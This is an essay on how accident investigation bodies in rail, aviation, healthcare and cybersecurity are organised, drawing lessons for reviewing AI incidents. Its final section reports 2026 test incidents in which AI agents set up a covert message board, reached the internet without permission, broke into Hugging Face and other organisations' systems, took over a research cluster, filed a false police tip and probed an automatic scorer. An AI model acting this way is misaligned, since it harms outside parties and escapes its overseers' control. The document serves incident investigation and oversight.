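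The researcher then assigned each cause to one of three levels. The lowest level covers causes involving equipment and front-line staff, such as a broken wheel or a driver's mistake. The middle level covers those involving the company and its management, such as poor maintenance arrangements. The highest level covers those involving regulators, associations and government, such as unclear regulations.

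| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, all kinds of accident | 22 | 40 | 14 |
| Railway reports | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Average length in pages | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Median number of causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Causes involving equipment and front-line staff | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Causes involving the company and its management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Causes involving regulators, associations and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |

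Much of the difference in the number of causes comes from the length of the reports. Boards B and C both named about 1.3 causes per page, and Board A about 1.7. Board C's reports also varied more than the median suggests. The eight reports named 135 causes, an average of 17, so a few of them must have been much more detailed than the rest.

Naming more causes does not make a report more accurate. An investigator could write 78 sentences about a brake failure and still be wrong about its cause. Cedergren and Petersen accept that the number of causes is not a sufficient measure of quality, but they argue that understanding how several factors combined requires a detailed account. That seems reasonable, and a report with six causes probably leaves something out.

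The three boards were much more alike in the levels at which they found causes. Boards A and B used formal methods of analysis and Board C used no particular method, yet all three put roughly seventy to eighty per cent of causes at the lowest level and almost none at the highest. Formal methods seem to have had little effect on this distribution. The total number of causes still matters to a reader, because an average report from Board A named about three causes involving regulators or government, while Board C named one in about every second report.

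### Investigators who find what they look for

Cedergren and Petersen also interviewed two people from each board. No board had more than four dedicated railway investigators, and most had technical or operating backgrounds, for example as train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic controllers. None of the boards had specialists in how regulators and governments contribute to accidents, and Board C had no access to experts in psychology or human factors either. Cedergren and Petersen conclude that investigators tend to concentrate on areas they know. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find".

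If that explanation is right, the three boards' errors were correlated even though the boards worked in different countries and did not answer to each other. An AI incident body staffed entirely by machine-learning engineers might be very good at explaining what an agent did, but less likely to ask why the company approved the test or why no regulator looked at it.

Experience could make the problem worse. According to the engineer Jens Rasmussen, whom Cedergren and Petersen cite, investigators typically stop asking why something happened when they run out of information, reach a familiar abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or find something they know how to fix. Someone who has handled hundreds of cases recognises more events and knows more remedies, so may stop sooner. That often saves time, but it is a drawback when a new kind of failure resembles an old one.

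The comparison can't establish that the investigators' backgrounds determined what they found, because all three boards employed similar people and none was staffed mainly by lawyers or psychologists. No one knows what share of the causes actually involved regulators. Counting sentences could understate the importance of a missing rule, since it may take only one sentence to point out but many to describe how an axle broke.

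Three boards are also too few to explain why Board A's reports were so much more detailed. Board A had investigated several kinds of accident for longer than the others, but it also worked in another country and investigated different accidents. Staff numbers don't explain the ranking, because the largest board came second. The coding was fairly consistent. When a second person coded about a third of the reports, the two coders agreed on 80% of the sentences to count as causes, and on the level of 96% of those.

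Some further evidence suggests that the mix of staff matters. In about a decade of railway reports from the NTSB and Norway's board, the NTSB, which is larger and has more varied expertise, appeared to spread its recommendations more evenly across levels and to pay more attention to the higher ones. But the comparison covers only two boards, which also differ in their procedures and their ideas about how accidents happen.

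We can't tell from these studies whether boards improve with practice. The three Scandinavian boards had few railway cases to learn from anyway. Each published about four to ten railway reports a year, including those on trams, subways and general themes. People at all three complained of a shortage of resources, and they sometimes struggled to finish a report within the desired 12 months. To find out whether the boards got better, researchers would have to follow each one for many years and have someone else reinvestigate a sample of its cases.

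### Boards that cover several kinds of transport

A small board can try to gain expertise by merging with boards that investigate other kinds of accident. All three Scandinavian boards covered more than one kind of transport, but some benefited much more than others. Board B trained all its investigators in the same general skills, used one method for every kind of accident and kept a common pool of specialists. Its investigators also helped colleagues from other sectors with interviews and other general work on large cases.

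At Board C, the aviation and railway investigators shared a building but almost nothing else. They considered their sectors too specialised to learn from each other, and cited differences in culture and tradition. Putting cybersecurity and AI investigators in the same agency could easily have the same result if each group kept working as before. The benefits at Board B came from common training and specialists, which separate agencies could also share, though probably with more effort.

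In *Multimodality in transport accidents* (2023), Daniel Mauriño, a safety adviser to the International Civil Aviation Organization, doubts that copying other countries' mergers is wise. He regards the trend towards boards that cover several kinds of transport as irreversible, but says each country should first decide what local problem a merger would solve. A merger without a clear purpose could damage the credibility of investigations. Thirty years after several such boards founded an international association, it had members from only 18 countries. Mauriño has heard unofficially that some of these boards are merged mainly on paper, which is how Board C looked to Cedergren and Petersen.

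Mauriño also argues that investigators need different skills for collecting evidence and for analysing it. In most boards the same people do both, although they are trained mainly to collect evidence. That worked well enough when most accidents had technical causes, because engineers could use the same knowledge for both jobs. It works less well when the causes include management decisions, staff routines and regulation. Mauriño argues from long professional experience and doesn't test the claim with data, but it fits Kahneman and Klein's example of the auditor who is better at working with hard data than at spotting fraud.

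For AI incidents, one group could extract logs and rerun the model while another worked out why the company's safeguards had failed. A large body could more easily afford to staff both groups. But the split would also make an independent second review cheaper, because a second team of analysts could work from the evidence the first group had collected. That team would catch errors in reasoning, but it would miss evidence that nobody had thought to collect.

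Mauriño also criticises the NTSB's use of "probable cause". He thinks the term suits equipment failures, where the fault is usually distinct, much better than accidents in complicated organisations, where it draws attention to one factor among many and encourages readers to blame that factor. He lists twelve countries, including Canada, France, Japan and the UK, that have replaced it with terms such as "risk factors". The NTSB keeps it because federal law requires it. A single national body would apply its idea of causation to every investigation in the country, so a poor choice would do more damage there than in one of several competing bodies.

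Stoop and Kahan report that the Dutch railway board, founded in 1956, considered it wasteful to repeat the accident investigations that the railway company and a government inspectorate already carried out. The board left disciplinary questions to those two bodies and examined management, training, equipment and infrastructure. Its members included technical experts from Delft University of Technology, magistrates and experienced railway operators, which probably helped them look for causes beyond the driver.

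The Netherlands merged this board with the boards for other kinds of transport in 1999, and in 2005 merged the combined board into a general one that also covers accidents outside transport. Stoop and Kahan admire the Dutch approach, but Stoop himself worked at Delft, and they don't test whether the board's findings were more accurate than the company's or the inspectorate's.

### How an industry learns from accidents

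A board can make an industry safer without getting any better at investigating, because thousands of engineers and pilots can use each correct explanation of a crash that it publishes. Falling accident rates are therefore poor evidence that investigators learn from experience.

Aviation's safety record isn't clear evidence that investigations themselves improve safety. According to Stoop and Kahan, about 430 people died in aviation accidents worldwide in 2004, roughly the same number as in 1945, although air travel had grown 200-fold. Investigations led to many practical improvements, including better knowledge of metal fatigue and better teamwork among crews. But aircraft also got jet engines, radar and other improvements over the same period, and Stoop and Kahan say it is still debated whether investigations were a main contributor.

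In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied what individual US airlines learned from their accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose earlier problems had a wider variety of causes later had fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes make people search more deeply, whereas simple explanations such as pilot error let them stop early.

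The benefit of variety applied mainly to specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology. If AI developers differ in the same way, some will learn most from detailed analysis of their own failures and others from reading about their competitors' failures. Shared records would help the second group no matter who investigated the incidents. But this help would be smaller if all the investigators looked for the same few causes, because the records would show less variety than the incidents had.

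In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations around the world that launch rockets into orbit. The organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on how large the failure was and how much experience they already had.

Rockets are an unusually favourable case for learning from failure because a launch failure is hard to overlook, whereas an AI agent can fail without anyone noticing. The rocket results are a reason to investigate failures thoroughly, and perhaps to keep records of them for a long time. They provide little evidence about who should investigate, since the organisations that learned were the ones launching the rockets. Neither study could assign failures at random, so some of the improvement may have come from extra money or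 attention after an accident.

### What happens to the recommendations

Even a correct investigation cannot prevent accidents unless someone acts on its findings. Cedergren (2013), in *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, examined what happened to 105 recommendations that the Swedish accident board made about railways between 2004 and 2011. About six months after each investigation, the national railway safety authority told the board what it and others had done in response.

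| Reported response | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Action completed | 13 | 12% |
| Action started | 45 | 43% |
| Action planned | 28 | 27% |
| No action, because it was outside the recipient's role | 9 | 9% |
| No action, because it was unnecessary or irrelevant | 10 | 10% |

Six months is a short time to change a railway, so the low completion rate is less worrying than it looks. But some planned actions may never have happened, and Cedergren did not assess whether the completed ones helped. The authority described almost every recommendation as "considered", including those it did not act on.

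Cedergren then interviewed 14 people from the board, the authority, the organisation that runs the tracks and several train companies to find out why 18% of the recommendations had led to no action. One reason was disagreement about the authority's job. The board wanted it to examine train companies' safety systems in detail, while the authority thought the companies were responsible for their own systems and that it should not become part of them. The authority also refused recommendations it believed it had no legal power to carry out.

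The other reason was a gap between the board's analysis and its advice. In one case, carriages rolled away because staff unfamiliar with the location had failed to secure them. The board recommended that the authority make sure companies could check their staff's competence. The authority replied that it already did this, and the report had not explained how its checks had fallen short. A board that mostly analyses equipment and front-line staff will often have this difficulty when it tries to change what a regulator does.

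The refusals also call for caution because the authority was judging criticism of its own work. All ten recommendations it rejected as unnecessary or irrelevant concerned its certification and inspection work. An AI agency that both investigated incidents and regulated developers would have the same conflict of interest. It would find its own recommendations easier to carry out, but would have less reason to recommend changes to its own work.

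Independence from the industry also has a drawback, because outsiders can misunderstand the system and make recommendations that nobody can carry out. Most of Cedergren's interviewees still valued the board chiefly for its independence and broad view. One interviewee, from the safety authority, doubted that the board was better than others at investigating details.

In the US, the NTSB itself decides whether a recipient has done enough. It says recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. If we also count the 1,143 that were still open in September 2025 as not yet implemented, the share falls to about 75%. That is still an impressive record for a body that can't give orders, but we can't compare it with the Swedish figures, which were measured after only six months.

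Some federal agencies resist for a long time. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered the response unacceptable for 197 open recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies, including 60 to the FAA and 62 to the agency that regulates car safety. The NTSB also gets results informally. It counted 356 safety improvements in 2025 that were made without a formal recommendation, in some cases because its investigators had discussed a problem with the company during the investigation.

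A dramatic accident can speed up both safety recommendations and the response to them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Within six weeks the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations to keep helicopters away from airliners there. According to the NTSB, the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The full investigation took another year and ended with 50 recommendations.

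Congress became involved well before then. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, prepared for two congressional hearings on the collision and other major investigations, and in July 2025 she spoke at a press conference on new aviation safety legislation held by the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. NTSB staff also help legislators draft bills, so the board can press for laws that impose rules it can't make itself. An AI investigator could do the same, but the model that caused an incident may be out of use before Congress votes, whereas helicopter routes and airliners stay in use for decades.

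## Case histories of central review bodies

The NTSB's investigation of the Boeing 737's rudder is probably the best example of a central body recognising a fault that separate reviewers would have struggled to see. It took ten years, and people outside the board made some of the most important contributions.

### The Boeing 737 rudder

On March 3, 1991, United Airlines flight 585 was approaching Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right, dropped its nose and hit the ground almost vertically, killing all 25 people on board. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), a revised report on the crash, explains why the board's first investigation ended in December 1992 without identifying a cause. The board thought the likely explanation was either a fault in the controls that turn the plane left and right or a rotor, a violent rolling vortex of air that can form near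 mountains. Investigators had found anomalies in the rudder system, but they thought the pilots could easily have countered any rudder movement these caused.

The rudder is the movable panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. The 737 had a single rudder panel moved by one hydraulic unit, while other airliners with two engines under the wings had several panels or several units. A valve inside the 737's unit had two slides, one within the other. If one slide jammed, the other was supposed to keep sending fluid in the right direction.

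The NTSB had an important clue before it finished its first report on United flight 585. On July 16, 1992, the captain of another United 737 was checking the rudder on the ground in Chicago when the left pedal jammed. Tests showed that the plane's hydraulic unit could move the rudder opposite to the pilot's command because the outer slide of its valve could travel too far. In November the board asked the FAA to require a new design. But the valve from flight 585 had slightly different dimensions, and it did not reverse when investigators pushed its outer slide as far as it would go. It was reasonable to rule out that explanation, but the investigators did not know that the valve could also reverse in another way.

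| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 3, 1991 | United 585 crashes near Colorado Springs, killing 25 |
| July 16, 1992 | A rudder pedal jams on a United 737 in Chicago |
| December 8, 1992 | The NTSB leaves the United 585 crash unexplained |
| September 8, 1994 | USAir 427 crashes near Pittsburgh, killing 132 |
| January 1996 | The NTSB sets up a panel of outside experts |
| June 9, 1996 | Eastwind 517 rolls suddenly near Richmond but lands safely |
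| August and October 1996 | The valve from USAir 427 sticks in laboratory tests |
| November 1, 1996 | The FAA orders inspections after Boeing finds the second kind of reversal |
| March 24, 1999 | The NTSB attributes all three events to a rudder reversal |
| March 27, 2001 | The NTSB adopts its revised report on United 585 |

The crash of USAir 427 gave the board a second wreck to examine but little data, because the flight recorder had stored only 11 measurements. In January 1996 the board asked a panel of outside experts to review its team's work on the aircraft's systems. Partly in response to the panel's recommendations, investigators chilled the valve from USAir 427 to about −40°C and pumped in hydraulic fluid at about 77°C. A new valve worked normally in the same test, but the USAir valve stuck several times.

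Nobody watching the tests saw the mechanism reverse, but Boeing engineers then examined the data independently and ran further tests. They found that if the outer slide jammed away from its neutral position, a hard push on the pedal could bend the linkage enough to drive the inner slide too far. The rudder would then move the wrong way for as long as the pilot kept pushing. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the FAA, the board confirmed Boeing's result in its own laboratory tests on November 21, 1996. It tested a new valve and the valves from USAir 427 and Eastwind 517, and the USAir valve needed the smallest offset to reverse.

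The Eastwind incident mattered a great deal because everyone survived. The pilots could describe what had happened, and investigators could test the plane's valve, which they couldn't do with United 585's because fire and impact had damaged it too badly. The Eastwind flight recorder also showed that the rudder had moved without a command at the start of the upset. This is a good argument for requiring AI developers to report near misses and preserve the systems involved, as GovAI proposes.

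### What concentration contributed to the rudder case

By 1999 the 737 had flown 92 million hours, according to the NTSB, so the three events occurred at a rate of about one every 31 million hours. An airline with 200 of these planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would expect one in about 50 years. The three planes belonged to different airlines. If each airline had investigated its own case and kept the file to itself, none would have had a second case to compare. This is an extreme form of the pooling problem in the earlier calculation.

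Shared records would have solved part of that problem. Boeing and the FAA also knew about all three events, so they too could have connected them. But investigators also had to test parts from one flight next to parts from another, simulate all three flights and reopen a case that had been closed for years. The investigation was the NTSB's longest in aviation up to then. A single body with its own laboratory and the authority to keep the wreckage could do this work more easily than three bodies exchanging files.

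Concentrating reviews in one body did less to correct an assumption that the NTSB may have shared with Boeing. In the 1960s Boeing told the FAA that pilots could overcome a rudder failure by using the controls that roll the plane. Test flights during the USAir investigation showed that at about 190 knots, with the wing flaps slightly extended, those controls could not completely counter a fully deflected rudder. The board's experience with other accidents did little to help it spot the error before those flights.

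The NTSB's final judgment is plausible but not certain. The laboratory tests used much larger temperature differences than a normal flight would produce. On a Boeing test flight in December 1996, the valve housing and the fluid entering the unit differed in temperature by at most about 7°C. In the laboratory, the USAir valve worked normally at a difference of about 55°C and stuck only in tests where the difference reached 100°C. The valve also had no marks from a jam, but this is weak evidence against one because the laboratory jams left none.

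Boeing disputed the conclusion in a submission hosted by the FAA (2022), arguing that the NTSB should not call a theory the probable cause without conclusive evidence. The company pointed out that the board had applied that standard to United 585 in 1992. Boeing's engineers had discovered the second kind of reversal, but Boeing also had a stake in how the board used their discovery. An AI review body that depends on a developer's engineers should expect both indispensable help and resistance from that developer.

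The board left some room for doubt, saying only that the rudder "most likely" reversed. It judged a mountain rotor very unlikely to have brought down United 585. It also concluded that the pilots could not have been expected to diagnose a reversed rudder and respond correctly in time.

In March 1999 the NTSB asked the FAA to convene a separate engineering board, with members from Boeing, other manufacturers, government and universities. The board found 30 "Class 1" failure modes, the most serious category, and 16 "Class 2", according to FlightGlobal. James Hall, the NTSB's chairman, said the engineers had identified dozens of failures and jams that could cause a loss of control, besides the one in the NTSB's report (Aerospace Online, 2000).

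The engineering board's list was longer partly because its task was different, so the length doesn't mean that the board was better at investigating. According to its own summary, on the FAA's website, the board looked for possible failures without considering how probable they were, while the NTSB had been trying to explain three particular events. Still, the NTSB had spent years on the rudder and left dozens of potential faults for others to find, so it was wise to ask the board to look.

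### Three authorities and one crash in Ethiopia

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed about five minutes after leaving the ground in Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high, so new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The same software had contributed to the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia less than five months earlier.

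Regulators saw a pattern in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes without waiting for an investigation. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash. The EU's aviation safety agency followed on March 12 and the FAA on March 13. A single world regulator might have acted as quickly as China or as slowly as the US. With several regulators, the most cautious could act first and put pressure on the others.

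Under the international rules in Annex 13, Ethiopia led the investigation and the NTSB took part. Specialists at the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, extracted the flight recorder data under Ethiopian supervision. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) says the bureau conducts independent investigations but is responsible to the country's transport ministry. The Ethiopian state also owns the airline.

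The Ethiopian investigators published their conclusions in December 2022. They blamed "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS and held Boeing solely responsible, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

The BEA thought that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew, though it did not deny that MCAS had contributed. Its comments focus on the time before MCAS first activated. When the stall warning began just after take-off, the pilots should have disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle. Instead, the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, succeeding on the third attempt, and the engines stayed at take-off thrust. The aircraft later exceeded its 340-knot speed limit, reaching 375 knots at times.

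After MCAS first pushed the nose down, the captain pulled back on the control column with a force of 100 to 125 pounds, but used the electric trim switch, which could have relieved that force, for only two seconds. The crew later used the switch for nine seconds, which cancelled the second MCAS movement but not the first. They then cut off the electric trim, as the procedure for this kind of failure required, and could not trim the plane by hand. The BEA says that the speed and insufficient trim had made the forces unmanageable.

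The BEA thought the first officer, who had only 300 hours of flight experience, was probably overwhelmed. It wanted the report to analyse why the crew acted as they did, including how the airline trained its pilots. After the Lion Air crash, the airline had distributed information about MCAS without making sure that anyone learned from it. Its electronic document system could not show whether pilots had read and understood the information.

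The investigators and the BEA also disagreed about how much evidence to publish. The BEA regretted that the report left out parts of the cockpit recording that revealed the first officer's difficulties. It could notice the omission because its own specialists had recovered the recording. A reviewer who received only the finished report could not have known what was missing, so a second reviewer of an AI incident should have access to the original logs, not just what the developer or first reviewer selected.

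The Ethiopian bureau did not have to accept the other authorities' comments. Its final report left out the NTSB's comments on the draft, which were about the lack of attention to human performance, and the NTSB published them itself on December 27, 2022, which it called an unusual step (NTSB, 2022). According to Flightradar24, the NTSB said the investigators had made substantive changes to the report after its review. On January 24, 2023, the NTSB published further comments setting out its concerns about several findings (NTSB, 2023).

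The BEA and the NTSB's agreement against a third authority is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because they had worked together on the case and relied on much of the same technical evidence, some of it from manufacturers. For example, the BEA cited an analysis by the faulty sensor's manufacturer, which concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. That may well be right, but the company had a reason to prefer a bird strike to a manufacturing defect.

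All three governments also had something at stake. The Ethiopian bureau was judging an airline owned by its own government, while the NTSB represented the country where the aircraft was built and certified. The BEA's criticism is harder to explain by national interest, but the BEA may still have misjudged how much weight to give the crew's mistakes. The pilots faced several alarms within seconds, all caused by a single sensor, and MCAS would have been dangerous even if a better-trained crew could have coped with it.

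The other authorities added an account of the crew's actions that was missing from the official conclusions. No higher body decided who was right, but airlines could improve their training without such a decision, even if they thought MCAS was the main cause. Boeing had to fix MCAS even if the crew had made serious mistakes. A central body might have published one clear verdict, but readers would then have been less likely to learn that experienced investigators disagreed.

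### England's maternity investigations

English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals, used to investigate their own maternity units when a baby died or suffered a severe brain injury around the time of birth. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists found many of these investigations inadequate. Its Each Baby Counts programme identified 1,136 such babies born in the UK in 2015. The local reviews contained enough information for its assessors to judge the care in only 727 cases. In about three-quarters of those, the assessors thought different care might have changed the outcome.

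In April 2018 a national body, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, began to take over these investigations in England, and within about a year it covered every trust. The government expected roughly 1,000 investigations a year, or an average of about eight for each of the roughly 130 trusts providing maternity care. The change therefore gave one organisation access to far more cases than a typical trust would have had, but, as at the NTSB, many investigators shared the caseload.

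The investigators' experience at East Kent Hospitals suggests that independence mattered as well as the number of cases. They kept finding similar problems there, including staff who misread recordings of babies' heart rates, and raised their concerns with the trust. The trust had all of its own cases, so it did not need national data to see the pattern. In October 2022 an independent inquiry led by Bill Kirkup concluded that up to 45 babies might have survived if the trust's care had met the expected standard. Many of those deaths happened before the national programme began, so the figure can't be used to judge the new investigators.

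National investigations were also designed to take longer, with a target of six months, while trusts had 60 working days (about 12 weeks) to complete a local investigation of a serious incident. A longer investigation may be more thorough, and the national body invited families to contribute and sent them the report, which trusts had often failed to do in local reviews. But families had to wait longer for an explanation, and a hospital that delayed changes until the report arrived would leave other patients at risk. These are reasons to judge a central body by its speed and its treatment of the people affected, as well as the quality of its reports.

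Because national investigation was introduced gradually, researchers could have made a useful comparison like the one in the Swedish cancer study. They could have given independent experts files from trusts that had moved to national investigation and trusts that had not yet, and asked them to judge the explanations without knowing who wrote them. The number of babies harmed would be a poor substitute for these judgments, because maternity units were making many other changes at the same time.

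In October 2023 the government replaced the branch with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), a legally independent body that investigates patient safety across England. But the maternity programme went to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work to the regulator too. That would simplify the system, but investigators might find it harder to criticise the regulator's own inspections. The same conflict of interest appeared when Sweden's railway authority assessed recommendations about itself.

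### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, under a presidential order, to learn from major cyberattacks. Its members were senior officials and private-sector experts who kept their other jobs. The board could not compel companies to give evidence.

The board published only three reports. They covered a vulnerability in Log4j, which is widely used software; Lapsus$, a group of young hackers; and a 2023 break-in in which hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for US officials and others. The presidential order had called for the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into the networks of several federal agencies, but the board never published a review of that attack. When a single body chooses which cases to investigate, a case it skips may not get a public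 investigation.

The Microsoft case shows that a review body can depend on others to detect an incident. Staff at the State Department noticed the break-in in June 2023 because they had paid for detailed logs and written their own alert for unusual access to email. The review board began work after the attack was public. It concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

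The board also got Microsoft to correct part of its explanation. In September 2023 the company had said that the hackers probably obtained a crucial digital key from a file saved when a system crashed. It later realised it had no evidence that the key was in the file, but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board completed only three reviews in three years, too few for a large caseload to explain this result. The members' existing expertise, their access to Microsoft and their willingness to keep asking are more likely explanations.

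On January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had not finished its recently opened investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The FBI and other agencies could continue their own work on the attack, but the board was the only group whose job was to produce an independent public account.

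Presidents cannot abolish the NTSB in this way, because Congress established it by law. But that law does not fully protect the board's members if the president can dismiss the heads of federal agencies at will, as Gadinis expects after Trump v. Slaughter. Separate review bodies would be harder to remove if states, universities and foreign governments ran some of them and kept copies of the records, but they would not necessarily be safer if the same minister controlled them all.

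### Europe's network of investigators

In October 2010 the EU adopted Regulation 996/2010, which kept air accident investigation with national authorities and joined them in a network, rather than creating a single EU agency. According to the regulation's preamble, the network would build on existing co-operation and use the countries' investigators as cost-efficiently as possible. These practical reasons don't imply that a central agency would have judged accidents less accurately.

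Each EU member state must have a permanent authority for investigating aviation accidents, independent of aviation regulators and of anyone else whose interests might conflict with its work. A small country may have very few serious accidents to learn from, so its authority can ask another for help or delegate an investigation to it. A network of these authorities organises training, encourages common methods and arranges peer reviews, in which authorities examine one another's practices. The EU also keeps central databases of safety incidents and investigators' recommendations.

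This arrangement gives the countries shared records and access to experienced colleagues without putting one body in charge of every case. But a country can fail to ask for help when it needs it. Peer review may also miss mistakes in individual investigations if reviewers look mainly at an authority's procedures. The US states could use the same model for AI incidents.

The EU's choice of a network doesn't show whether networks investigate better, because nobody knows how a single European agency would have handled the same accidents. The rudder case shows that a central body can connect accidents that individual airlines would have seen in isolation, but not how often central bodies do so. The NTSB reopened its investigation of United 585 because another 737 crashed, and without that crash the first report might still stand.

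## How AI failures of 2025 and 2026 were found and reviewed

AI developers mostly investigate their own failures and decide which outsiders may check the findings. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic turned to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. The table covers five incidents from that year.

| Incident | First to notice | Time taken to notice | Who investigated | Outside check |
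|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face | Days | Both companies, with security firms | METR and Redwood Research, for dates that OpenAI chose |
| Anthropic models break into outside systems (from January) | Anthropic | Three to four months for the oldest case in the first disclosure, about seven for one found later | Anthropic and the firm that built the tests | METR, under an agreement signed by September |
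| Agents at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) target outsiders (July) | AISI | Days | AISI | None reported |
| Anthropic models file visa applications and a false police tip (May to August) | Anthropic | Two to three months for the tip | Anthropic | None reported |
| Agents in a test involving Trajectory Labs probe Epoch AI's website (October) | Unclear | Two months at most | Both organisations, in separate reports | Readers can compare the two reports |

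All five failures happened during tests of AI agents. Testers keep detailed records and often switch off safeguards, so these failures may not be typical of ordinary use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face's machines. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on May 12, on a server that supplied them all with software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they turned the server into a message board. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who rebuilt the server after an outage in early July did not know about the board. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new board, and by July 11 they were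 running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, when AI tools that sort its security data flagged it. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI pointed to unusual account activity, and a day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, according to OpenAI's technical report, had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

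Once the companies compared evidence, they connected the two cases within a day. If Hugging Face already had the server's name by July 16, an outside investigator with access to its files could have gone to OpenAI three days before OpenAI's own alert. An earlier warning would have been useful because the agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and they gained full control of a research cluster on July 19. A central body might have made the connection, but so might any system for sharing technical evidence quickly. OpenAI's experience is a reason not to expect too much from concentration, because one company had the evidence from May, early July and mid-July, and its staff still did not put it together in time.

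Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published the 91-page report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

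The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI considers attempts to look up solutions online a main cause of the incident. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI also describes the agents' interest in the scorer, so this is partly a difference of emphasis, but it could affect prevention, because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

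METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope of METR's investigation. The scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process, so METR could not examine why the warning in May had gone no further. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR stated that it had noted every omission important to its conclusions.

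METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and still depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers had influenced judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. The auditors in Gujarat had a much stronger reason to please the factories that paid them, but any reviewer who needs an invitation has some reason to be careful. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong wanted OpenAI to give a neutral investigator the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has.

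### Failures found only by looking back

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a model in a simulated hacking exercise had broken into a real organisation's systems because a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed. The incidents might have stayed hidden much longer if OpenAI and Hugging Face had not disclosed theirs.

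Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. It found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, so preparing for the outside review exposed another failure before METR had investigated anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used AI to examine the 9.2 million that an initial pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

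Even so, Anthropic did not find July's false tip to the Philadelphia police until late September. The big scan may not have included that test, or the reviewers may not have thought the tip was comparable to a break-in. Even a very large search can miss incidents if it leaves out the relevant tests or targets the wrong kind of failure.

Anthropic's judgment of the three incidents also changed. In July the company thought they were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. It was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. In September it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and favoured evidence that let them continue.

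The researchers reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they received. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, still took harmful actions when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model may have stopped by luck, because it continued its attack in most of the reruns.

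Anthropic says its first diagnosis was hasty because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It corrected the mistake in under six weeks by spending more time and using better methods, without reviewing more cases. Expecting METR to read the same transcripts may have encouraged Anthropic to be thorough, but there is no way to tell how much.

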